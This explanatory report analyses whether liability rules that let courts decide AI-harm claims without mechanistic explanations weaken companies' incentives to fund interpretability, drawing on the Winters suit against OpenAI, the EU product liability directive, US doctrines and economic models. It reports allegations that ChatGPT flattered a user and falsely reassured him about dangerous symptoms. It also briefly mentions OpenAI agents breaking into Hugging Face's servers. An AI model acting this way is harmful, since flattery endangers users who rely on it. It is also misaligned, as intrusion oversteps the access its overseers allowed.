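# Whether legal rules that do without explanations of AI models reduce companies' incentive to fund interpretability

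## The argument and the terms it uses

Large AI models are opaque, meaning that neither their users nor their developers can say how the internal computation led to a given output. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to explain, predict or change its behaviour. AI companies pay for much of this research, and the amount depends partly on what they expect it to earn or save them.

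Explaining an AI system's behavior might save money in legal claims. But when a system injures someone, a court can often decide who bears the loss without finding out why the system behaved as it did. It can presume a fact until someone disproves it, or hold a company liable regardless of how careful the company was, and insurance can spread the cost. These arrangements help injured people, but if courts do not need explanations of AI models, companies may see less reason to fund the research that would supply them.

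### A claim about medical advice

Scott Winters, a pastor in his fifties, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT with the model GPT-4o in June 2024, at first for geography, politics and Bible study, and later for his chronic gut and pelvic problems. In 2025 ChatGPT interpreted his test results, gave him a diagnosis and a recovery plan, and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had replied that this was "not something dangerous". These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them yet.

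The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reported in May that most of the cases over GPT-4o are now grouped in California state court as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, places the Winters suit in the same proceeding.

In an ordinary injury claim, the injured person bears the burden of proof, which means they lose if a fact they need stays unproved. Winters has to show that OpenAI was careless or its product defective, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered damage. Damage is the easiest of these to show, and what else he must prove depends on the kind of liability. Under fault liability, also called negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove carelessness but must still show causation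 and often a defect. California law treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Winters's lawyers plead both tests as well as negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that US courts have typically viewed software as a service and not as a product, so it is unsettled whether Winters can rely on strict liability.

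His lawyers also invoke a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute is meant to prevent, to the kind of person it is meant to protect. The statute here bans the practice of medicine without a licence. The lawyers also cite a statute on AI systems that pass for licensed clinicians, but it took effect only in January 2026, after the injury. If the court accepts the presumption, OpenAI will have to prove that it took due care. Winters must still prove causation, because the presumption doesn't arise until he does. Other legal systems go further. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, for example, has presumptions that cover defect and causation too.

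Liability insurance applies once these questions are decided, or when a claim is settled without a trial over them. An insurer agrees, in return for a premium, to pay the damages, and usually the legal costs, that a company incurs when it injures others. A premium is risk-based if it falls when the company shows that it has reduced the risk.

### Where opacity gets in the way

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, explains why legal tests of intent and causation are hard to apply to opaque systems. The tests developed around people, who leave e-mails behind and can testify. A program that learns from data leaves no such evidence, and its design may reveal little about what its makers intended. Bathaee gives the example of a trading program instructed only to maximise profit. If it does so by manipulating the market, its makers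 may never have intended or foreseen the manipulation, in which case a charge that requires intent fails.

Bathaee describes two problems with causation. First, negligence law limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and he argues that if even a system's creator cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. Second, other rules require a link between the wrong and the loss. He imagines an investment fund whose AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund must show that it relied on the lie, but the AI chose the shares and may have given the false information no weight.

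How bad this is depends on the system. Bathaee calls a model a strong black box if nobody can find out, even afterwards, how it reached a decision or which inputs mattered. Experts can probe a weak black box to loosely rank its inputs by importance. He concedes that both categories are idealisations.

The foreseeability argument seems to require too specific a prediction in a case like Winters's. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular message about his groin. It could more easily have foreseen that a chatbot might give somebody bad medical advice, since its system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, listed health applications and emotional overreliance as areas for more research. Bathaee himself proposes a similar approach for systems that act without supervision, in which courts would consider the foreseeable effects of deploying a system nobody understands.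 The investment fund's problem is harder to solve because the model's reasons are the fact in dispute, whereas Winters relied on the advice himself and can testify to that.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented accident in which a street-cleaning robot hits a colourful baby stroller parked in front of a similarly coloured banner. The injured side has every advantage, including the robot's logs and technical documents. An expert could therefore show that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that the sensors had worked. That might be enough for prima facie evidence of a defect, but it would not rule out other explanations. The stroller might have rolled into the robot's path, vandals might have put stickers on the banner that fooled the vision system, or a software update might have raised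 the confidence the robot needs before it treats something as an obstacle. The manufacturer could also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

So opacity makes it hard to say what was wrong with a system, and hard to tie that flaw to a particular output. It does much less to obscure what happened after that output. Winters has to show that OpenAI's design choices led to the messages he received, and that the messages led to the clots in his lungs. Evidence for the second link would come from doctors and chat records, as it would if a human had given the advice.

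### What can stand in for an explanation

A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of a model produced an output and how. In Winters's case, it might show that a component that responds to a user's wish for reassurance suppressed the advice to see a doctor. His pleading contains no such explanation, and his lawyers rely on evidence from outside the model.

They have the chat logs, which show what he asked and how ChatGPT answered, and OpenAI's system card as evidence of what the company knew. They also cite a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 medical vignettes under 16 conditions each and collected 960 responses. The product missed high-risk emergencies in more than half of the acute cases. The test is weaker evidence than it seems because Winters had used GPT-4o, not ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, though his lawyers maintain that the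 newer product uses the same architecture. Finally, they argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT stop the conversation in a medical emergency, because it does so when users request copyrighted song lyrics.

Outside evidence can help the defence equally well. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised Oxford study with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots diagnosed 94% of the cases correctly when researchers typed in the full clinical details, but people who consulted the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. A developer could use this to argue, without examining the model's internals, that much of the error comes from what users leave out. An expert can also run a saved copy of a model and test how changing the inputs changes the output, as Bathaee recommends for weak black boxes. This may produce very good evidence of how the model behaves, but it does not identify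 the internal parts responsible.

Winters's lawyers blame, among other things, the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree, but the false reassurance might equally have come from plain medical error. The logs can't be used to tell which was the cause, though a mechanistic explanation might be. A court that applies the consumer-expectation test may not need to know, because a product that talks a sick man out of going to hospital is less safe than people expect, whatever the cause. The difference could matter more in a negligence claim, because OpenAI may have taken different degrees of care over flattery and medical accuracy.

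### The argument in four premises

The argument that these legal shortcuts weaken interpretability research runs as follows.

1. Courts can decide many claims about harm from AI without a mechanistic explanation.
2. Mechanistic explanations therefore lose value as evidence.
3. Nothing else the law does makes up for that loss.
4. Legal value is a large enough part of the total value of understanding a model to move research budgets.

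Therefore companies fund less interpretability than they otherwise would.

The Winters pleading illustrates the first premise but does not prove it, because a judge may later find the pleaded case insufficient. The premise also covers only "many" claims, and Bathaee's investment fund is an example of a case it does not cover.

The second premise follows less directly from the first than it appears to. In a footnote on the investment fund, Bathaee observes that shifting the burden of proof only moves the black-box problem to the other party. If that is right, a presumption could make explanations more valuable to developers, who would now need them to defend themselves. Whether it does depends on what a court accepts as a rebuttal. OpenAI might rebut the presumption with records of careful testing, without explaining how its model works, or it might find that such records are not enough.

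Judging the third and fourth premises requires separating three kinds of value that understanding a model can have. One is evidence value, which is what that understanding is worth to a party in winning, losing or settling a legal claim. Either side can benefit from it, and its value can be negative, as when a company's own research helps prove the case against it. A developer might use an explanation to rebut a presumption or to support a development-risk defence, which holds that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

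Prevention value is the value a developer gets from understanding a model well enough to avoid harm it would have to pay for. If researchers at OpenAI had found what turns a worried question into a soothing answer and corrected it before release, the finding would have saved the company a lawsuit without ever being shown to a court. The third premise is false if liability raises prevention value by as much as it lowers evidence value. Bathaee doubts that strict liability works this way for opaque systems, because a developer who cannot predict a harm cannot take precautions against it. His objection is strongest if opacity is permanent. If research can reduce opacity enough for developers to take precautions, a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to want that research.

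Product value is the value of understanding a model in order to make it work or sell better, regardless of the law. For example, a model that flatters less may be a better product even in a country with no liability law. The fourth premise fails if most of the money for interpretability is spent for its product value. In practice, one project may have all three kinds of value, and a company's budget will not show which of them was the reason for funding it.

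### Less than under which rule?

The conclusion that companies fund less interpretability than they "otherwise" would requires a comparison. Two are possible, and they favor opposite answers.

Under the claimant-must-explain baseline, the injured person must prove the mechanism or lose. No legal system applies this as a general rule, but the case of Bathaee's investment fund comes close to it. Under the developer-must-explain baseline, the developer must explain what its model did or lose.

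US credit law comes fairly close to the second. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that lenders could not excuse a breach by claiming that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. It added that explanations based on an approximate copy of the model might not be accurate enough. O'Shaughnessy thinks the rules may have created a market for tools designed to satisfy them, which is roughly what a supporter of the argument would predict. He also thinks they may lead lenders to prefer simpler models, and a lender that switches to one avoids opacity without paying anyone to make sense of an opaque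 model. The rules also don't demand a mechanism, since lenders need not describe exactly how each factor affected the application.

A hypothetical legal claim shows why the choice of baseline matters. The claimant suffered $10 million of harm after following a chatbot's advice. The claimant can prove from the logs what the chatbot produced, and doctors attribute the injury to the advice, but nobody can explain the model.

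Under the claimant-must-explain baseline, the injured person loses and the developer pays nothing. An explanation would be worth up to $10 million as evidence, but only to the injured person, who has no access to the inside of the model. The developer has no legal reason to look for one because it wins without it. If the court switches to strict liability and accepts the logs as sufficient, the developer owes $10 million. Any research that would prevent the next such injury is then worth $10 million to the developer, where before it had no legal value. Compared with this baseline, doing without explanations gives the company a reason to fund interpretability.

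If the baseline is instead the developer-must-explain rule, and a satisfactory explanation defeats the claim, the same switch to strict liability removes a reason to fund interpretability. Before the switch, the developer can save $10 million by producing such an explanation. Afterward, it pays whether or not it can explain the model. It still gains by preventing the next injury, but it had that reason before the switch too.

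Presumptions are harder to classify than strict liability, because their effect depends on what evidence courts accept in rebuttal. A developer that can rebut a presumption with test records and evidence of sound procedures does not need a mechanistic explanation, though it may offer one. But if courts come to accept only a mechanistic explanation, the presumption has the same effect as the developer-must-explain baseline.

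## What presumptions, strict liability and insurance remove from a trial

Whether courts can decide claims about AI without a mechanistic explanation depends largely on what the law requires each side to prove. The European Union has written rules to address this problem, while American judges mostly apply older doctrines developed in cases involving falling barrels and faulty cars.

### The European product liability directive

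The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software. It replaces a 1985 directive under which it was disputed whether software counted as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from December 9 in the original text. GPT-4o is older than that, so the example here is a hypothetical European user who has the same conversations as Winters with a chatbot released in 2027 and suffers the same injury.

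His rights will depend partly on where he lives, because a directive takes effect through national laws. All 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass them, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's survey from about August, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since published its law (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), but as of December 4 the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

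Under Article 10, the European user must first prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

This definition concerns how safe the product is, so the user can choose how to describe the defect. He could allege that the chatbot tells people with symptoms of a blood clot not to worry, and support this with his logs and repeated tests. If he instead alleged that the developer's training method rewarded flattery, he would have to connect that flaw to the messages he received. The model's opacity makes that difficult, so a sensible lawyer would lead with the first description.

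One bad answer may not be enough to prove that a chatbot is defective. A chatbot that misses one emergency in a million might be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The court would then need to know how often the chatbot fails and how serious the failures are, but researchers can measure this without examining the model's internals.

#### Disclosure

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts must consider trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. They can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in the Council of the EU's version, the defendant may also have to create new documents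 by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has.

The European user could therefore obtain test results, complaints from other users and any internal research on false reassurance. But Article 9 does not oblige the developer to find out why the model produced an answer, which is much more work than compiling existing evidence. If nobody at the company has studied the relevant part of the model, the company has no explanation to disclose. It is also unclear whether courts will order developers to give claimants' experts a copy of the model to test, which might be more useful than any document.

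#### Presumptions

Article 10 contains five presumptions that can relieve a claimant of proving the defect, the causal link or both.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Applies if the developer withholds test results, but probably not if it never ran the tests |
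| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that protects against this kind of damage | Defect | Depends on which requirements cover the chatbot; a lack of legally required logging would count |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Hard to use, because a fluent wrong answer does not look like a malfunction |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Easier to use once similar cases have established a pattern |
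| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The most promising for this user |

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. Nobody has to find the flaw in the glass. A chatbot that answered a medical question with gibberish might also qualify, but gibberish is less likely than a plausible wrong answer to stop a sick person from seeing a doctor.

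The presumption for excessive difficulty deals directly with opacity. In the recitals, the Council of the EU lists factors that can make a case too complex to prove in the usual way, including machine learning and a causal link that would "require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant does not have to prove the difficulty or describe the system features that create it, but must still give the court arguments for it. The claimant must also show that the product was likely defective or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage.

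This is good evidence for the first premise, because a claimant's inability to give a mechanistic explanation becomes a reason to lower the standard of proof. According to the recitals, the purpose is to help claimants without reversing the burden of proof, so the European user will still need his logs, evidence from his doctors and some evidence about the chatbot's general behaviour to show that a defect is likely.

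National courts will decide how much difficulty counts as excessive, and they have no cases under the new rules yet. Reed Smith notes that the draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording, which might let more claimants benefit. The directive generally forbids states from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether these drafts comply.

#### Rebuttal

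The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but Article 10 does not specify what evidence is enough, and the second premise depends partly on that.

A developer could use a mechanistic explanation in two ways. It could contest the difficulty of proof, since the recitals allow defendants to challenge every element of the claim. If it can trace the answer through the model and give the claimant a usable account, it can argue that proof is no longer excessively difficult and the presumption should not arise. Alternatively, it could let the presumption arise and use the explanation to disprove the defect.

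The problem with both is that an explanation of a dangerous answer will often identify another defect. If the developer showed that the chatbot's false reassurance came from gaps in its medical knowledge rather than from sycophancy, it would only have replaced one reason for finding the chatbot unsafe with another.

The better rebuttals therefore concern facts outside the model. The developer might show that the clots came from an existing illness, that the user would have stayed in his recliner anyway, or that he left out symptoms any competent adviser would have needed to recognise the danger. Medical records and the chat logs can support all of these. If the user was at fault, for example by ignoring his doctor, the court may reduce his compensation under Article 13. It cannot do so because a third party also contributed to the damage, so even proof that somebody else manipulated the chatbot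 would not help much if a defect had made the manipulation possible.

Mechanistic evidence would be more useful where the parties disagree about whether the product contributed to the harm at all. In the case of the street-cleaning robot that hit a stroller, the manufacturer has a defence if the stroller rolled into the robot's path too late for any robot to stop. Evidence about what the robot's vision system registered could establish that defence, and the manufacturer might not need to know how the system arrived at that result.

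#### The development-risk defence

To use the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. According to the recitals, courts should consider the most advanced knowledge accessible while the manufacturer controlled the product. For a chatbot on the developer's own servers, that period extends well beyond release. The developer also generally cannot escape liability by showing that a later update under its control introduced the defect.

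This defence would probably fail in the European user's case even if nobody presented evidence about the model's internals. Researchers can give a chatbot descriptions of patients with blood clots and check whether it tells them to go to hospital. If such a test would have revealed the problem, the defect was discoverable.

The defence is more likely to succeed when ordinary testing could not have found the defect. For example, a model might give good medical advice until a user mentions a rare combination of drugs, and nobody could have tested every combination. The court would have to decide whether the best interpretability methods of the time could have found the flaw. Any progress in interpretability therefore weakens the defence for every developer, including those that did not fund it, and this may affect how much companies want to know about their models.

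Article 18 also lets states remove the defence. They can keep existing rules that do so if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. New rules removing it must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of products. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany keeps it except for certain products of genetic engineering. A Finnish court would therefore not need to ask what interpretability researchers could have discovered.

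### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The product liability directive allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A job applicant rejected by a biased program has suffered none of these. Bathaee's investment fund is not a natural person and has lost only money, and in any case its complaint is against the company that lied to it.

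People whose losses the directive does not cover must usually rely on national law, often on fault liability. The European Commission argued in its September 2022 proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive that fault rules were unsuited to AI, because AI's opacity, complexity and autonomy could make it difficult or prohibitively expensive to identify the liable person and prove the claim.

The proposal included a presumption of causality. According to EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022), victims would no longer have had to explain in detail how a particular fault or omission caused the damage. They would still have had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output. Without the presumption, a claimant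 would have to establish this link by looking inside the model, or at least by experimenting with it.

The proposal would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The think tank cep noted that a claimant would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get that evidence from the defendant.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the job applicant must still prove fault and causation under her country's rules. In Europe, the first premise is much weaker for claims like hers than for physical injuries.

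The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on October 22, 2026, during a debate on global AI governance. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which anyone would hold the manufacturer liable, and called for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre right, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems.

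The conservatives did not all agree. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already covered certain aspects of liability. But Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, pointed out that fines under that act can punish a company without compensating anyone.

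*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during testing have made the argument more urgent. If such an agent broke into a company's servers, the product liability directive would do little for the company, because companies cannot claim under it.

### What Altman and Anthropic have proposed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc, citing a report in Politico, says it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Its effect on interpretability depends largely on whether a victim would have to prove carelessness. If the victim would not, server records that trace the attack to the company's agents might be enough to prove most of the case.

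Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned about advanced AI in a 2026 essay on the need to slow its development. Soares reports that the German Green Alexandra Geese responded in the October debate that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". Anthropic had taken a more specific position on liability in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large models that the governor later vetoed. The company wanted the state to focus on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they had caused, and to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

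Under that form of fault liability, a company would defend itself mainly with its plans and test records. An interpretability programme might make a safety plan look better, but the company would not have to explain the output that caused the harm.

### American doctrines

American law has no general counterpart to the European presumption for excessive difficulty, but older doctrines let a jury infer carelessness or a defect from the accident.

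The best known of these rules is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It comes from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. Barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, so the injured man did not have to show what the workers had done wrong. In general, the rule applies only if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence and the defendant was probably responsible for it.

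Winters would struggle to meet the first condition. Chatbots make medical mistakes even when their developers are careful, so a mistake alone is weak evidence of negligence. Even if he met the condition, the doctrine might not help him much. California treats it as a presumption that requires the defendant to produce evidence. The presumption would drop out once OpenAI offered evidence from which a jury could find that it took care, and test records could be enough. The jury could still infer negligence from the accident.

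The malfunction doctrine allows a jury to infer that a product was defective without proof of what the defect was. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that courts can choose to follow, sets two conditions for this inference. It was published by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have been caused solely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. For example, if the brakes of a new car fail on its first trip, the owner does not have to identify the faulty part.

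Courts have applied similar reasoning to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let an unintended-acceleration claim against Toyota proceed even though the plaintiff's experts had not identified a precise software defect. The same month, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable in another acceleration case after hearing from Michael Barr, an expert who had studied the source code. He explained how the failure of one software task could leave the throttle open, though he could not prove that this had happened in the crash. Even when the law does not require an explanation of the mechanism, one may be worth paying for because juries may find it persuasive. Barr's task was easier than it would be with a language model because people had written the code he studied.

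Neither the malfunction doctrine nor the European rule on obvious malfunctions would help Winters much, because his complaint is about ChatGPT's design. ChatGPT answered questions in fluent English, as OpenAI built it to do.

#### Alternative designs

Under the Third Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers still call this strict liability, but the jury has to weigh risks, costs and benefits, much as it would in a negligence case. The jury therefore still has to answer some of the questions that strict liability is supposed to remove.

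How much anyone needs to know about the model depends on the alternative design proposed. Winters's lawyers propose that ChatGPT should stop the conversation in a medical emergency. Without anyone having to explain the model, OpenAI could add such a safeguard around it, and an expert could test how many emergencies the safeguard catches and how many harmless conversations it interrupts.

It would be harder to argue that OpenAI should have trained the model differently, because an expert would have to predict that another training method would have produced safer answers without making the model much less useful. The direct way to check that prediction is to train a second model, which few claimants could afford. A mechanistic explanation could help if it identified the cause of the false reassurance and showed that removing that cause left the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

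California makes this easier for Winters. He does not have to propose an alternative design, and once he shows that the design caused his injury, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the state's other test, a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. This test involves no weighing of risks and benefits, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where jurors can judge the design from everyday experience, without expert opinion on its merits. People are used to asking for advice, but it is less clear that they know how safe a chatbot's medical advice should be, and OpenAI will probably argue that they do not.

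### What the jury used in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami decided a claim about a machine-learning system in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

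The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Much of their case was about Tesla's decisions around the software. The company had designed Autopilot's steering for highways but let drivers use it on other roads, and the plaintiffs' experts criticised how the car checked that drivers were paying attention. The jury also heard how Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promoted the system.

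Data from the crash were also important. Tesla had said it could not find the record the car had sent to its servers, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's own computer. The data helped show what the cameras had captured and what the software had detected before the impact.

Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal.

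The plaintiffs won without a mechanistic explanation of why Autopilot's neural networks failed to stop the car. They could argue that a safer system would not have operated on that road or would have detected that McGee was not watching the road. Winters's lawyers similarly argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation.

A single verdict is limited evidence, especially since juries do not give detailed reasons. Driving systems also tend to leave better records than chatbots. A list of detected objects shows an intermediate step between what the cameras captured and what the car did, which Winters's chat logs do not. But the dispute over the crash data suggests that, for many claimants, getting existing records will matter more than explaining what happened inside the model.

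### Recourse and insurance

Once the injured person has won, companies may still argue about which of them should bear the loss. Suppose the European user's chatbot was a health app that a small company had built on a large developer's model. If the app and the model, as its component, were both defective, both companies can be liable for the whole damage. The user can collect from either, and neither can limit its liability to him by contract. Whichever company pays can then seek recourse from the other under national law.

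The source of the defect matters in this second dispute. The model's developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect is due to the app's design or to instructions from the app company. An app company that has substantially modified the model outside the developer's control counts as a manufacturer itself. The two companies might therefore argue over whether the false reassurance came from the original model, from additional training or from the app's instructions to be encouraging.

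An expert can settle some of this by running the original model without the additional training, or removing the instructions, and seeing whether the dangerous answers persist. But those answers may appear only when the model and the instructions are combined, and then each company can blame the other. A mechanistic explanation would be useful evidence in that case, and the developer would be better able to produce one, since the app company may have no access to the model's internals.

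The companies can avoid much of the argument by agreeing beforehand who will pay. A clear contract can make an explanation unnecessary between companies, just as a presumption does between a company and an injured person. Reed Smith advises businesses to check whether their contracts settle who will pay and give them access to information they might need to defend a claim. Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree not to seek recourse against a small company whose software it uses.

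Insurance shifts the loss to the insurer without deciding liability, so Winters would have to prove the same facts even if OpenAI were insured against his claim. But the insurer may prefer to settle, particularly if the experts would cost more than the claim is worth. Then no court decides whether ChatGPT was defective, and nobody has to explain its answer. The insurer may still want to know whether the same thing will happen again, because that affects what it should charge for the next policy.

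## What understanding is worth to a developer under each liability rule

An insurer cares whether an accident will happen again because it may have to pay for the next one, and a developer has the same reason to care only if it expects to pay too. Economists worked out how liability rules affect a company's incentive to learn about risk long before the first chatbot lawsuits. Their results bear on two of the argument's premises: that mechanistic explanations lose value as evidence when courts can do without them, and that nothing else the law does makes up for the loss.

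### The accident model

The economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes damage d, so the expected total cost is

x + p(x)d

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. A company that spends less than x* allows accidents that would have cost less to prevent than the harm they cause, and one that spends more buys extra precautions that cost more than they save.

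Under strict liability, the company pays for its own care and for the damage whenever it causes an accident. Its expected cost is the same sum, so it chooses x*. Under fault liability, a court compares the company's care with a standard. If the standard is x*, a company that spends x* owes nothing for accidents and one that spends less owes the full damage, so the company again chooses x*. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm, but under fault liability it also has to determine how much care the company took and how much it should have taken.

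This assumes that the company knows the risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, consider a company that does not. Its activity may be safe, in which case an accident does little damage, or dangerous, in which case an accident does a lot. An ignorant company has to choose one level of care for the average case. An informed company can spend little if the activity is safe and more if it is dangerous. The value of the information is the cost that the company saves by choosing its care after learning the risk:

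value of information = cost of the best choice in ignorance − average cost of the best choices with knowledge

If the company bears the whole cost and is risk neutral (it cares only about averages), understanding its model cannot have negative value, because an informed company can always do what it would have done without the information. But the information can only help with decisions the company has not yet made. If OpenAI found out during Winters's lawsuit why ChatGPT gave him the advice it did, the finding would come too late to prevent his injury, though it might prevent someone else's.

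### A hidden flaw

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a medical chatbot. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw and gives dangerous advice to people who take a rare combination of drugs. If the flaw is there and the developer does nothing, users will suffer $50 million of harm. Retraining the chatbot to remove the flaw costs $15 million. Interpretability research would reveal for certain whether the flaw is there. The calculations leave out the cost of the research, so each result is the most the developer would pay for it.

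Suppose the developer is strictly liable and injured users can prove their claims with chat logs and medical evidence. Without the research, the developer can retrain the chatbot as a precaution for $15 million, or release it as it is and expect to pay 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million in damages. Releasing it costs less, so the developer does that. With the research, the developer retrains only if it finds the flaw, which costs 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million on average. The research is therefore worth $10 million − $3 million = $7 million. All of this is prevention value, since no one needs the research in court.

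Society gains the same $7 million, because $3 million of retraining replaces $10 million of injuries. For this reason, Shavell concludes in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability gives risk-neutral companies the socially right incentive to learn about the risks they create. Kaplow and Shavell reach the same conclusion in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (1992) about companies that seek advice on their liability before they act.

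The research's $7 million value depends on how unsure the developer is about whether to retrain. If the chance of a flaw were 30%, expected damages would equal the cost of retraining, and the research would be worth $15 million − $4.5 million = $10.5 million. If the chance were 90%, the developer would retrain even without the research. The research would save the $15 million only in the one case in ten where the chatbot was sound, so its value would be $1.5 million. If retraining cost more than $50 million, the research would be worth nothing, because the developer would pay the damages rather than fix the flaw.

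Bathaee doubts strict liability on the grounds that developers cannot take precautions against harm they cannot predict. The same calculation can account for this with a lower chance that the research works. If that chance were only 10%, the research would be worth a tenth as much, or $0.7 million, which might still pay for a small project. Bathaee is right about flaws that no research could find, but a developer rarely knows in advance which flaws those are.

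### Fault liability and what the developer should have known

Under fault liability, what understanding is worth to a developer depends on what the court expects a careful developer to know. Shavell's 1992 article compares several versions of the rule, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise and extend that comparison.

In one version, the court asks only whether the developer took enough care given what it actually knew. A developer that knows nothing about the flaw can release the chatbot without being careless, because retraining as a precaution would cost $15 million and prevent an expected $10 million of harm, so it pays nothing. A developer that does the research has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and would then have to retrain or owe $50 million, so it expects to spend 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million. The research makes the developer $3 million worse off, although society would gain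 $7 million from it. Shavell finds that companies have too little incentive to learn under this version.

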